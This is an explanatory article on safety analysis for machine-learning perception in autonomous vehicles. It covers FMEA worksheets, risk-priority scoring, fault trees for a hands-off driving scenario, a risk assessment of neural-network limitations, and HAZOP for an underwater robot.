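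| Usual column | Column in the ML FMEA |
|---|---|
| Process step | Machine-learning pipeline step |
| Failure mode | Potential failure mode of the machine-learning model |
| Cause | Potential causes in the pipeline |
| Current controls | Current best practice or process control in the pipeline |

They also filled in these four columns, so a team starts with a list of failures and controls and has to add the effects and ratings. Each row links a step to a failure mode, its cause, and a control. For example, in the preprocessing step, the failure mode might be that the detector misses signs in shadow. The cause is a program that darkens images too much, and the control is to have a person check a sample of the processed images.

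To find the causes, the analysts apply guide words to each step, much as in a HAZOP. For preprocessing, they use "missing" to identify poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" to identify wrong scaling, and "too little" to identify inadequate *feature engineering* (calculating useful new inputs from the raw data).

The template gives all three of these causes the same failure mode, "insufficient data preprocessing". This describes a badly executed step, but according to its heading, the column is for failures of the model. To rate severity, the team needs to know the effect on the road, which it can't determine until it works out what the model then does wrong, such as missing signs in shadow. A team that uses the template should therefore rewrite many of the entries in this column for its own model.

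The engineers noticed that the failures fall into three groups: problems with data, limitations of the model, and problems with deployment. They planned to study whether these groups could also serve as guide words. An analyst could use the groups to decide where to look, but guide words such as "missing" or "late" are more helpful for imagining what could go wrong there.

### Requests, checks, tests and feedback

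A data request can be incomplete, prioritize the wrong things, or arrive so late that the data are out of date when training begins. For the first two failures, Schmitt and colleagues recommend a clear definition of the problem and advice from experts in the field. For late requests, they recommend constraints on where and when to collect data, for example by season, time of day or rainfall.

A constraint on the season would have prevented the failure of the pedestrian detector trained without winter images. The article mentions seasons because they may change while a team waits for its data, whereas this team was prompt but made too narrow a request. The control still works, and a program can check it. If the request says that 20 percent of the images must come from December to February, the program can count the dates. "Clear problem definition" is much harder to check, so a useful row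 would name the document that the reviewers must compare with the request, such as the description of the operational design domain.

In data validation, the main control is a *schema*, a list of the fields every record must have and the values each field allows. A record for a traffic sign might need an image, a timestamp, four coordinates for the bounding box and a class from a fixed list. The validation program rejects a record with three coordinates or with the class "stpo", but it accepts a stop sign mislabelled "give way" because that class is on the list.

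Other checks compare data from different sensors or times. If the lidar and the stereo cameras disagree about how far away a wall is, one of them may be out of alignment. A comparison with earlier recordings can reveal dirt on a lens. But none of these checks would reveal that a dataset contains no signs with ivy on them, since every record in it could be perfect. To notice what is missing, the team needs a list of what the dataset should contain, which comes from the data request.

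One failure in the tenth step that engineers easily overlook is a test set that depends on the training set or derives from it. For example, a team might split photographs of the same physical sign between the two sets, or add artificial fog to training images and use them as test images.

The published control is an "independent data set", but two data sets can be independent in one respect and not in another. They can contain different signs from the same town, or signs from different towns that the same camera recorded in the same summer. Even if the images differ in every way, the labellers may have followed the same faulty instructions. The team has to decide which of these similarities could hide a dangerous weakness.

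A poor test set also affects the rest of the worksheet. Suppose ten rows have good detection ratings because the final test would catch the failure. If the test set turns out to share its signs with the training set, all ten ratings are wrong. An FMEA treats its rows one at a time, so the template will not show that the ten rows depend on the same test. A team can find such dependencies by separately listing the rows that rely on each control.

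Step 11 covers the time after release. Schmitt and colleagues suggest collecting data on the model's predictions and their outcomes, monitoring for changes in conditions, and using *safety performance indicators*. These are measurements with an agreed range, and the team can treat a value outside the range as a warning before anyone gets hurt.

A missed stop sign is hard to measure because it leaves no entry in the car's object database. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a map that shows a stop sign where the detector reported nothing, or a safety driver who had to brake. The team could set a limit of 0.5 percent for mapped signs that the detector doesn't report. Some map entries will be out of date, so someone would have to check the images before counting an unreported sign as a miss.

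The article recommends regular retraining with new data, but it also advises against *online learning*, in which a model changes while in use. The two recommendations are compatible if engineers retrain the model offline and test each new version before release. Each retraining repeats the pipeline and could introduce the same failures again.

### Three rows for a stop-sign detector

The template leaves the ratings to its users. The three rows below use illustrative scores to show how a team might complete it for a stop-sign detector like Hawkins's. Occurrence is the likelihood that the cause arises in one pass through the pipeline.

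| | Data request | Final test | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Guide word | Missing | Incorrect | Missing |
| Failure mode of the model | Misses stop signs with ivy on them | Misses many signs outside its training set | Misses a new type of temporary stop sign |
| Cause in the pipeline | The request does not mention plants | Training and test sets share physical signs | The sign is newer than the data, and cars keep no record of misses |
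| Effect | Car enters a junction without stopping | Car enters a junction without stopping | Car enters a junction without stopping |
| Existing control | Spot checks of images | Overall test score | Complaints from users |
| S × O × D before | 10 × 6 × 9 = 540 | 10 × 7 × 8 = 560 | 10 × 5 × 9 = 450 |
| New control | Experts compare the request with the operational design domain; separate test on overgrown signs | A program keeps all images of a sign together; second test on other roads | Cars send images when the map shows a stop sign and the detector reports none |
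| S × O × D after | 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 |

Severity is 10 in every row because the accident at the end of each row could kill someone. In an online question-and-answer session in June 2025, four of the method's developers explained that the severity ratings come from an FMEA of the whole system (transcript: Torc, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, 2025). The machine-learning team therefore can't complete its worksheet alone.

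A calculation could replace some of the guesswork in the first row. Suppose the team tests the detector on 60 different overgrown signs and it finds them all. The team can then be 95 percent confident that the detector misses at most 5 percent of such signs. If 5 percent of stop signs have ivy over part of them, the car would drive past at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of stop signs for this reason. That is half the 0.5 percent that the vehicle's engineers allowed in the earlier example. This figure is more informative than the drop from 540 to 80 because the team can compare it with a safety requirement.

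The third row is less reassuring than its score suggests. The new control cannot stop a road authority from introducing a new sign, so occurrence stays at 5. Detection improves to 3 only because the team will learn of the problem after some cars have driven past the sign. In a factory, detection normally means catching the faulty part before it reaches a customer, so a strict rater would leave the detection score at 9. To prevent the accident, engineers could make the car slow down wherever the map shows a stop sign, even if the detector finds none.

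### How a fatal failure can rank below a nuisance

After the improvements, the row for the final test has a score of 60. Suppose the worksheet also has a row for the preprocessing program blurring images slightly. The blur makes the detector recognise signs a little late, so the car brakes more sharply than passengers like. The team rates this 4 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection.

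10 × 2 × 3 = 60

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

A team that works in order of RPN would deal with the uncomfortable braking first, although only the other failure can kill someone. A row rated 1 × 6 × 10 would also score 60, though its effect would be barely noticeable.

In the question session, the developers of the ML FMEA said the RPN indicates risk and lets a team compare defects. The comparison is unreliable because the ratings are ranks, which order failures without measuring how far apart they are, so a severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a 4. On the radiotherapy scale in the hospital example, occurrence ratings of 1 and 10 represent failure rates at least 500 times apart, but multiplication treats them as ten times apart. A low rating in one column can also offset a high one in another, so an overly optimistic detection rating can give a deadly failure a low RPN.

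In June 2019, the American carmakers' group AIAG and the German carmakers' association VDA replaced the RPN in their joint *FMEA Handbook*. Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table that gives an *action priority* of high, medium or low. The table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Its entries for severities of 9 and 10 are as follows.

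| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Action priority corrects some of the worst RPN rankings. A deadly failure with ratings of 10, 4 and 2 has an RPN of 80, while a moderate one with ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has an RPN of 125. Under the handbook, the deadly failure is a high priority and the moderate one is a low priority.

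The new method does not separate the pair with scores of 60 and 64, because both are low priority. This is defensible if the deadly failure's ratings of 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection are well founded, since even a deadly failure may need no further work once it is rare and easy to catch. But the ratings for a training pipeline are often guesses, and a small change in one can make a large difference to the priority. If a colleague rates the deadly failure's occurrence at 4 instead of 2, its priority rises from low to high. A team that wants to avoid extra work therefore has a reason to choose an occurrence rating of 3, which keeps the priority low.

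Action priority is clearly better than RPN for the feedback row. The row's ratings of 10, 5 and 3 still make it a high priority, even though its RPN fell from 450 to 150, which looks like good progress. The team therefore needs to do more than collect reports of missed signs.

The 2025 template still calculates an RPN, six years after the car industry's handbook dropped it. A team can easily switch to action priority because it uses the same three ratings.

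### Controls that do not fit their failures

Some of the published controls would do little about the failures next to them.

| Step | Failure | Published control | A control that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Ingest data | Delays make the data out of date | Check the data for accuracy and completeness | A limit on the age of the data |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts the data | Automate feature engineering | Compare samples before and after scaling |
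| 5. Preprocess data | Inadequate feature engineering | Keep records of all changes to the data | Automate feature engineering |
| 6. Train model | Wrong choice of algorithm | Tune the hyperparameters | Train several kinds of model and compare them |
| 9. Deploy model | The vehicle's computer is too weak | Automate the deployment | Measure memory use and speed on that computer |

In the preprocessing step, the automation of feature engineering appears one row too early. Tuning also seems misplaced in the training step, where it would suit the third failure on the list, a poor choice of parameters. These look more like editing mistakes than flaws in the method, and Schmitt and colleagues corrected some of them almost immediately. In their conference slides, the controls for a wrong algorithm are to understand the problem, document the available data, and compare several models by cross-validation.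 In the online session, they said that automated deployment should include a check that the model fits the memory and processing power of the vehicle's computer.

Still, the article recommends the template as a checklist, and people tend to trust what is already on a form. An engineer might see "hyperparameter optimisation" beside "wrong algorithm", confirm that the team does it, and lower the occurrence rating from 6 to 3. This would halve the RPN, but the model would still use the wrong algorithm. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), a general standard for the method, describes the result of an FMEA as better designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out".

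Several entries are also of little use for a camera-based detector. For example, the article suggests recursive feature elimination and LASSO, two techniques for removing unhelpful input variables. They suit a model that predicts from a table of measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A neural network for images learns its features from the pixels, so there is no list of variables to shorten.

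### Evidence, replies and interests in 2025

The 2025 article does not apply the method to a real model. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of concept is still needed, and they describe safety analysis for machine learning as a new field with few examples. In June they reported that Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. They also invited other organisations to join a group to compare experiences and publish the results.

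Some of the article's claims go too far without such results. The engineers suggest that the ML FMEA can address "many if not all" of the activities that the main standards for autonomous vehicles require or recommend. But those activities include testing complete vehicles and deciding how much risk is acceptable, neither of which can be done with a worksheet on training. Elsewhere they more modestly present the method as one part of a safety management system and safety case, and in the online session they repeatedly said it was no "silver bullet".

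One participant asked how the method would cover dangers that nobody had thought of. The panel replied that the method can't guarantee finding them all, but that going through the pipeline step by step helps a group of experts think of more. Another participant asked how to tell whether a control is rigorous enough. The answer was that the FMEA doesn't determine this, because the required rigour depends on the vehicle's safety goal. If the goal allows ten failures in a billion hours, for example, the team would have to work out how reliable its image checks must be. Nobody showed such a calculation, which would be very difficult because a few wrong labels may do no harm if they are scattered but a lot of harm if they all concern the same kind of sign.

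The panel also insisted that a manufacturer must do its normal hazard analysis first. An assessor would not accept the worksheet without one.

Their best argument for the method was that a worksheet that separates the pipeline's steps encourages a team that has found a weakness to work out which step failed. Without that analysis, engineers who learn that a car misses certain objects often just write "improve the training data" as the remedy. But the images may be fine, and the labellers may have made the same mistake in all of them. In that case, adding more images with the same labelling instructions would make no difference.

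The panel suggested that a process FMEA could also uncover deliberate tampering, such as mislabeling images so that the car will misbehave. The worksheet can include tampering, but the occurrence rating is hard to interpret. Tampering lacks the typical frequency of accidental mistakes because a saboteur can choose the step with the weakest checks.

Both companies benefit if the method becomes popular, because Torc needs a convincing way to argue that its trucks are safe and TÜV Rheinland sells safety assessments. They also have close ties. In *Advancing Safe Machine Learning*, Torc calls TÜV Rheinland its "safety partner", and Bodo Seifert, the co-author from TÜV Rheinland, previously worked with the team at Torc. These connections are a good reason to want evidence from outside the two companies before accepting that the method makes models safer. The rows may still be right, and anyone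 can check them because the template is free.

### The 2026 version

A year later, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, presented a revised method with two more stages.

The first is a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses system-level hazards. The team can then base its severity ratings on this analysis. For the stop-sign detector, the team would establish that driving past a sign can kill and that the car must recognise signs from a certain distance. Step Zero is also the natural place to decide whether the car needs a learned detector at all, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed.

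The other new stage, Step 5, covers the construction of *ground truth*, the answers that the team treats as correct, or of reward signals. This fills the gap for labelling. Reward signals are for models that learn by trial and error, such as those in some robots. The robot receives a score for what it achieves, rather than a label of right or wrong for each movement. If engineers reward a warehouse robot only for the number of boxes it moves, it may learn to throw them. The guide words "incorrect" and "missing" apply here too, since the engineers have left damage out of the score. The paper illustrates the benefits of the two additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

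Schmitt and colleagues also gave the revised method severity, occurrence and detection criteria specific to machine learning, because the traditional criteria had caused ambiguities in practice. Occurrence, for example, could be ambiguous because a machine-learning team may write only two data requests a year, whereas a factory that assembles thousands of rollers can count how many it crushes. One engineer might rate the chance that a request omits something, while another rates how often cars will encounter the missing kind of sign. For the overgrown signs, the first might reasonably choose a 6 and the second a 3.

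The paper also relates the method's documents to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, TR 5469 and UL 4600. This could save a manufacturer a lot of work, because the same worksheet might provide evidence for several standards. The manufacturer would still have to persuade its assessor that the analysis is thorough enough.

The paper describes the ML FMEA as having matured into a "proven, practice-driven methodology", with perspectives from the car, aerospace, robotics and defence industries. The applications are an important advance on 2025 because they show that teams can use the method on real kinds of system. But proving that it finds faults a competent team would otherwise miss would require comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

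### VDA's doubts about FMEA for software

The German carmakers' association (VDA), which co-published the 2019 handbook, now finds in its draft guide *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) that the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for evaluating software risks. It also considers existing risk analyses too slow and laborious, and says they can miss risks because analysts overlook an operating condition or an interface.

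The guide explains that an FMEA covers only the systems, processes and functions that the team knows about, so it misses states that nobody has specified or modelled. This is a particular problem for software, which can move between a great many states and behave in ways its designers did not foresee.

This criticism also applies to the ML FMEA. The row about ivy exists only because somebody thought of ivy. Guide words such as "missing" help by prompting analysts to ask what the data request has left out, but the analysts still have to think of the answer themselves.

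Other parts of the criticism are less relevant to the ML FMEA, because VDA deals mainly with design FMEA, which examines the functions of the software, and excludes risks in production processes. VDA lists AI models among the software to analyse but has no procedure for their training. An engineer who starts from the finished software has to imagine every situation in which it could go wrong. A training pipeline is more manageable to analyse because it has about a dozen steps and people can describe what happens in each.

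VDA also still rates FMEA as suitable for software. It describes the method alongside 14 others and advises that a combination is often best. One of these, *common cause analysis*, looks for a single problem that affects several functions, and it also covers the development process and its tools. It would suit the test set that ten rows of a worksheet depend on.

The guide also gives a traffic-sign recognition example, which rates the function's importance and the need for protection. It recommends combining the camera with map data and messages from other vehicles or the roadside, and testing with temporary signs, at roadworks and at night. Temporary signs are the problem in the feedback row above. An ordinary map won't show a sign that workers put up this morning, so slowing down at mapped junctions would help only with permanent signs.

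The guide's future is uncertain. In January 2026, VDA QMC (2026), the association's quality management centre, was collecting comments on the draft and expected to finish the guide by the end of March. By June, it had moved the project back to the pre-draft stage, with a new project application due in the third quarter and completion in late 2027. The November 2025 text is therefore useful as an account of the problems that car companies see, but not as an agreed industry position.

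### When someone else trained the model

The ML FMEA works best when one organisation controls the whole pipeline. Many teams start with a pretrained model and train it further on their own images, as Hawkins's team did with a network from an autonomous truck. These teams can complete the worksheet for their own data, but they may not know who wrote the data request for the original training, how the labellers worked or what the test set contained.

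If the car company has no images of signs at dusk and doesn't know whether the truck company collected any, its team has no evidence to enter in the worksheet. The detection rating should then be high unless the team itself tests the model at dusk.

VDA's draft describes a useful procedure for sharing risk analyses between a supplier and a customer. The customer asks for the supplier's analysis and the assumptions behind it, compares those assumptions with the conditions in its own vehicle, and analyses the differences as new risks. In VDA's example, a supplier specifies a sensor for temperatures up to 85 °C, but the carmaker installs it in a place that reaches 100 °C.

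The same comparison would work for the truck network. If its training images came from a camera 2.5 metres above the road and the car's camera is at 1.3 metres, parked vehicles will block the car camera's view of some signs that were visible from the truck. The carmaker would add a row for signs behind parked vehicles, collect images of them from the lower height, and test the model on those images. It would not need to repeat the supplier's whole analysis.

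This depends on the supplier having done an analysis and being willing to share it. VDA warns that confidentiality can hinder sharing, and a model downloaded from the internet may come with no analysis. With a general-purpose language model, a carmaker can still analyse its own steps from fine-tuning onwards, but the first half of the worksheet will mostly list what the carmaker does not know. The remaining protection has to come from tests on the carmaker's own data, limits on what the model may do, and other parts of the vehicle that can catch the model's mistakes.

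## A cause tree for hands-off driving

A process FMEA works forward from a step in the pipeline to an accident, while deductive analysis works backward from the accident. In February 2026, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm published a case in which they traced a collision during hands-off driving back to a fault in what a model had learned. They call their diagram, which resembles a fault tree, a cause tree.

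### Gates, cut sets and arithmetic

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top, and *gates* connect it to its causes. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. The *basic events* are at the bottom, and the analyst does not break them down further.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through a shutdown system with two detection channels and two valves. The first channel has two sensors (S1, S2) and a logic unit (L), and fails if any of the three fails. The second has a sensor (S3) and a relay (R), and fails if either does. One channel is enough to detect the danger, and one valve (V1 or V2) is enough to contain it. The system therefore fails if

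((S1 OR S2 OR L) AND (S3 OR R)) OR (V1 AND V2)

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and includes no unnecessary events. To find these sets, the analyst works down from the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one set, while each input of an OR gate starts a new set. This tree has seven minimal cut sets, of which six are pairs with one part from each channel and one is the pair of valves. It has no sets with only one event, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises looking for because they are often the weak links.

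Two rules give the probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B, given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, the first rule becomes P(A) · P(B). If both are rare, the last term of the second rule is tiny, so engineers usually add the probabilities of the cut sets. In Jahanian's example, each valve has a 0.00655 probability of failing when needed. The probability that both fail is 0.00655², or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The other six cut sets add only 0.2 × 10⁻⁵, so better sensors would hardly improve the system.

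Adding the input probabilities is less suitable for learned components, because their errors are often not rare. If an OR gate has ten independent inputs, each with a probability of 10 percent, the sum is 100 percent, but the correct probability is about 65 percent.

Independence matters much more. Jahanian's valves are identical, and NASA warns that a single manufacturing defect can make identical valves fail together. If 5 percent of valve failures have such a shared cause, the probability of losing both valves is at least 0.05 × 0.00655, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is seven times the figure for the whole system. The analyst has to add the shared defect to the tree as a separate event, where it forms a cut set on its own.

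### A road beside the motorway

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a car with level 2 driving automation, where the driver supervises and remains responsible. On suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings, drivers can take their hands off the wheel while the car steers. A learned perception module checks whether the car is on such a road.

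In the scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The module wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or an object.

The engineers assessed this under two standards.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
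| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not rated |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM | Residual risk assessment required |

Under ISO 26262, the severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to only 6, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, the engineers have to investigate further because neither severity nor controllability is zero. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM rating does not mean a learned component is harmless. They are right, because ISO 26262 does not cover functional insufficiencies.

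But the QM rating is doubtful. Raising any of the three ratings by one step would give ASIL A. E2 may be right on average but not for someone who commutes on such a road. C2 applies only if at least 90 percent of drivers would prevent the harm. The engineers justify the QM rating by saying that the driver is responsible for switching on the feature only in safe conditions, but elsewhere in the paper they point out that drivers may not know what those conditions are. A driver who has just been offered hands-off driving has little reason to doubt that the road is suitable.

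The next step under ISO 21448 is to compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. The paper lists several principles for setting one. For example, the new system should be at least as safe as the existing one, or its benefits should outweigh any new risks. In this case, the engineers assumed the risk was too high, without estimating it, so that they could demonstrate how to derive requirements to reduce it.

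### Back to a latent learning problem

The cause tree has a collision at the top and leads back to a "latent learning problem". For example, the module might have learned to recognise motorways by their crash barriers, because few other roads in the training data had any. This weakness has no effect until the car is on an ordinary road with barriers.

The steps of the scenario also fit into a small fault tree. The tree below is an illustration and not the published diagram.

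| Event | Gate | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | AND | Hands-off driving is on outside its domain; the car leaves its lane; the driver does not correct it |
| Hands-off driving is on outside its domain | AND | The module places the car on the motorway; the driver accepts the offer |
| The module places the car on the motorway | OR | Learning problem; GPS error; outdated map |

This tree has three minimal cut sets, each with four events. A collision requires all four events in at least one set, but these events are not independent. A system designed for motorways is more likely to compute a wrong path on a road with junctions and worn markings. A driver who accepts the offer without checking the road may also be slower to notice that the car is drifting. If each event had a probability of 1 in 100 and they were independent, the probability of all four would be 1 in 100 million.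 If the learning problem still had a probability of 1 in 100 but made each of the other three events happen half the time, the probability would be 1 in 800.

### Nine requirements for the module

Abbaspour and colleagues start with a general requirement that the car use diverse sensing to make sure it is within its operational design domain. They then refine that requirement using desired properties of the model, the safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and protective measures inside and outside the car.

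| No. | Basis | Requirement, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General requirement | Combine GPS, camera and radar |
| 2 | Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of 5 metres, camera noise, or light to moderate bad weather |
| 3 | Reliability | Be at least 99% accurate, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| 4 | Equal performance | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas, and wet and dry roads |
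| 5 | Safety analysis | Calculate a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and slow down |
| 6 | Insufficiency: calibration | Check the camera and GPS every ten minutes |
| 7 | Insufficiency: drift | If the position drifts more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |
| 8 | Measures in the car | Rely less on a sensor that drops out; limit speed if combined confidence stays low |
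| 9 | Measures outside the car | Update the map every 24 hours |

The engineers describe the list as a proof of concept. It gives developers something to test, which "no latent learning problems" would not.

However, none of the nine requirements specifies what the training data must contain, although the tree leads back to learning. Requirement 5 would help if the module had low confidence about the road, but a model that has learned the wrong cue can be wrong with high confidence. The safeguards also need a hazard analysis, because requirement 7 could create a new hazard. A car that slows to 10 km/h on a real motorway because its position estimate has drifted could cause a rear-end collision.

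### One error in ten hours

At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours. One false classification in that time is therefore a rate of 10⁻³ per kilometre. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre, so the remaining safeguards may let through only one in a thousand of these errors.

Some errors are harmless, such as failing to offer the feature on a real motorway. If half the errors are of this kind, the safeguards may let through one dangerous error in 500. The driver cannot provide all this protection, because a C2 rating allows up to one driver in ten to fail. If every error were dangerous and almost every driver accepted the offer, the safeguards would be enough only if the car left its lane after no more than one wrong activation in 100. The paper gives no evidence that lane departures would be this rare.

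How reliable the module must be also depends on what counts as an "undesired event". The engineers mention both collisions and unsafe exits from the operational design domain. If driving hands-off on the wrong road already counts, a driver who later corrects the steering does not reduce the number of events, and the module would have to be far more reliable than one error in ten hours.

The two halves of the third requirement are also hard to reconcile. If the module classifies the road as often as it calculates its confidence, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 percent allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the other half of the requirement allows only one error, which would require an accuracy of about 99.9994 percent.

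The two halves might be compatible if a "false classification" means a whole period in which the module is wrong. One percent of ten hours is six minutes, in which a car at 100 km/h covers ten kilometres. A module that was wrong for six continuous minutes would then meet both limits. If the 1,800 errors were scattered one by one, a simple filter that waited for several matching classifications could remove nearly all of them. As with the missed stop signs, engineers can learn little about the danger from the average unless they know how the errors cluster.

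An overall accuracy of 99 percent also provides little protection in this scenario. The engineers rated its exposure E2, or less than 1 percent of driving time. A module could therefore be wrong on every road beside a motorway and still be more than 99 percent accurate. Requirement 4 might not reveal this, because it compares urban, suburban and rural areas but doesn't single out roads beside motorways.

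In a description of its Halos safety framework, the chipmaker Nvidia says a requirement should also state how certain its verification must be. To be 95 percent confident that the module makes at most one error in ten hours, a team would need about 30 hours of representative driving without an error. For the target of 10⁻⁶ events per kilometre, it would need about three million kilometres without an event.

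### The probability that a model learned the wrong thing

Suppose the engineers now want to calculate the probability of the collision. They can use records of many GPS receivers to estimate how often one fails. They can't estimate the probability of the learning problem this way, because every car has the same trained model. If they assign the problem a probability of 1 percent, they mean that there is a 1 percent chance that all the cars have it, not that one car in 100 has it. This number expresses their confidence in the training, and they have no series of comparable trainings to check it against.

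Safety engineers usually avoid this difficulty by leaving software errors out of the calculation and relying on rigorous development. Pai nevertheless gives the learned sign detector in his fault tree a probability. His justification is that although a trained model always gives the same answer to the same input, the inputs vary. The probability of failure is then

P(failure) = Σₓ w(x) · P(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the model is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability of encountering that input.

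This definition is sound, and it shifts the question from whether the model has a learning problem to how often the problem matters. But that frequency depends on who is driving and where. Suppose the module is wrong on one in 500 stretches of road beside motorways. A driver who comes to one of these stretches at random has a 0.2 percent chance of encountering an error, but someone who commutes on an affected stretch may encounter one every morning.

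The engineers also don't know all the inputs on which the model is wrong, so they have to estimate the sum from a sample. Pai calculates how many independent images would show that the error rate in a sample is close to the true one:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted difference between the two rates, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the team needs about 26,400 images. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images. The formula is conservative, and other methods may need fewer images, but the images must represent the conditions of use.

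Pai uses the probability only to set a requirement, which is easier to defend than using a guessed probability as evidence that the car is safe. Adee, in a thesis on highly automated driving, notes that fault trees assume independent basic events and that such analyses generally depend on expert knowledge. Both are problems when analysing a learning fault, because it can affect several branches of the tree and the experts may not have imagined it.

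It is also unclear which errors should count. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away. It therefore groups errors into patterns that occur during a drive. For hands-off driving, mistaking another road for a motorway for a moment is different from doing so throughout a bend with oncoming traffic. "Module classifies the road wrongly" is too broad a basic event because it includes both.

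A tree can still be useful without a probability for the learning problem, because its structure shows that the problem can start the whole sequence and the team can continue the analysis into the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) recommends fault trees for tracing a hazard to deficiencies such as a lack of pedestrian examples, but notes that somebody has to identify the hazard first. Here, the team could check whether the data request mentioned roads beside motorways, whether the labellers could tell them from motorways, and whether the test set included any. Each question leads to a row in a process FMEA.

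A team can't answer these questions with simple counts. One sample requirement in the dataset paper is at least 10,000 fully annotated images, which a team could meet with 10,000 pictures of real motorways. The paper also reviews the documentation of the public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. It finds only partial evidence that they are complete and representative, so a team that uses such data has little basis for a low probability.

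### From known limitations to hazards

A cause tree for one collision covers only the causes of that collision. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) instead works forward from five known limitations of neural networks to the harm each could cause in a car at level 3 or above that perceives its surroundings with cameras. It combines the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with a *threat analysis and risk assessment* from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, because an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidents.

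| Limitation | Possible hazard | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in the road |
| Inefficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow down perception |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot find a hidden failure | Someone causes errors that are hard to trace |
| Implausible output | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Someone inserts objects with unrealistic shapes |
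| Lack of robustness | A manipulated image leads to a crash | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road |

Pavlitska and colleagues rate the attacks on generalisation and robustness as high risks. They consider implausible output a relatively small safety problem but a larger security one. They acknowledge that they based the risk levels on their own judgement, not on incident data or wider expert opinion. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the list itself.

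The entry on explainability describes a problem that makes other faults harder to find. It is not a hazard in the usual sense, since a car does not endanger anyone merely because engineers can't explain its model. In an FMEA, it would belong with the detection ratings.

The safety goals are also very general. One is to ensure reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", which a team cannot test until it decides which scenarios to include. The hands-off scenario is specific enough to test, but somebody first had to think of the road beside the motorway.

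An analyst could use the five limitations as prompts at the bottom of the cause tree, where "latent learning problem" is too vague to act on. For poor generalisation, the analyst could ask whether the training data included roads beside motorways. For implausible output, they could propose a check that rejects "motorway" when the camera also detects a traffic light or a pedestrian crossing. For lack of explainability, they could ask whether engineers can find out that the module relies on crash barriers.

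Not all the answers will lead back to the training process. Pavlitska and colleagues separate limitations caused by data, training or labelling from those inherent in neural networks. Better data can often correct the first kind, but some researchers think sensitivity to tiny manipulations of an image is partly inherent. If they are right, the car would need safeguards outside the model even if a process FMEA found every mistake in the pipeline.

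## Guide words and a fault tree for an underwater vehicle

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives a team a list of guide words to try on every part of a design, which helps them think of situations like the road beside the motorway. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners applied HAZOP to an underwater robot with a learned object detector. They also tried to use the results to build a fault tree and estimate how often the detector is wrong.

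### How a HAZOP works

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the early 1970s to study flows through pipes. The method assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the *design intent*, what the designers want each part to do. The team divides the system into parts called *nodes* and lists the attributes of each, such as pressure or temperature. It then combines the attributes with *guide words*. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the node is a valve, the attribute is flow, and combining flow with the guide words "too much" gives the deviation "too much flow".

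For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action. The team should include people who know how others will operate and maintain the system as well as people who designed it.

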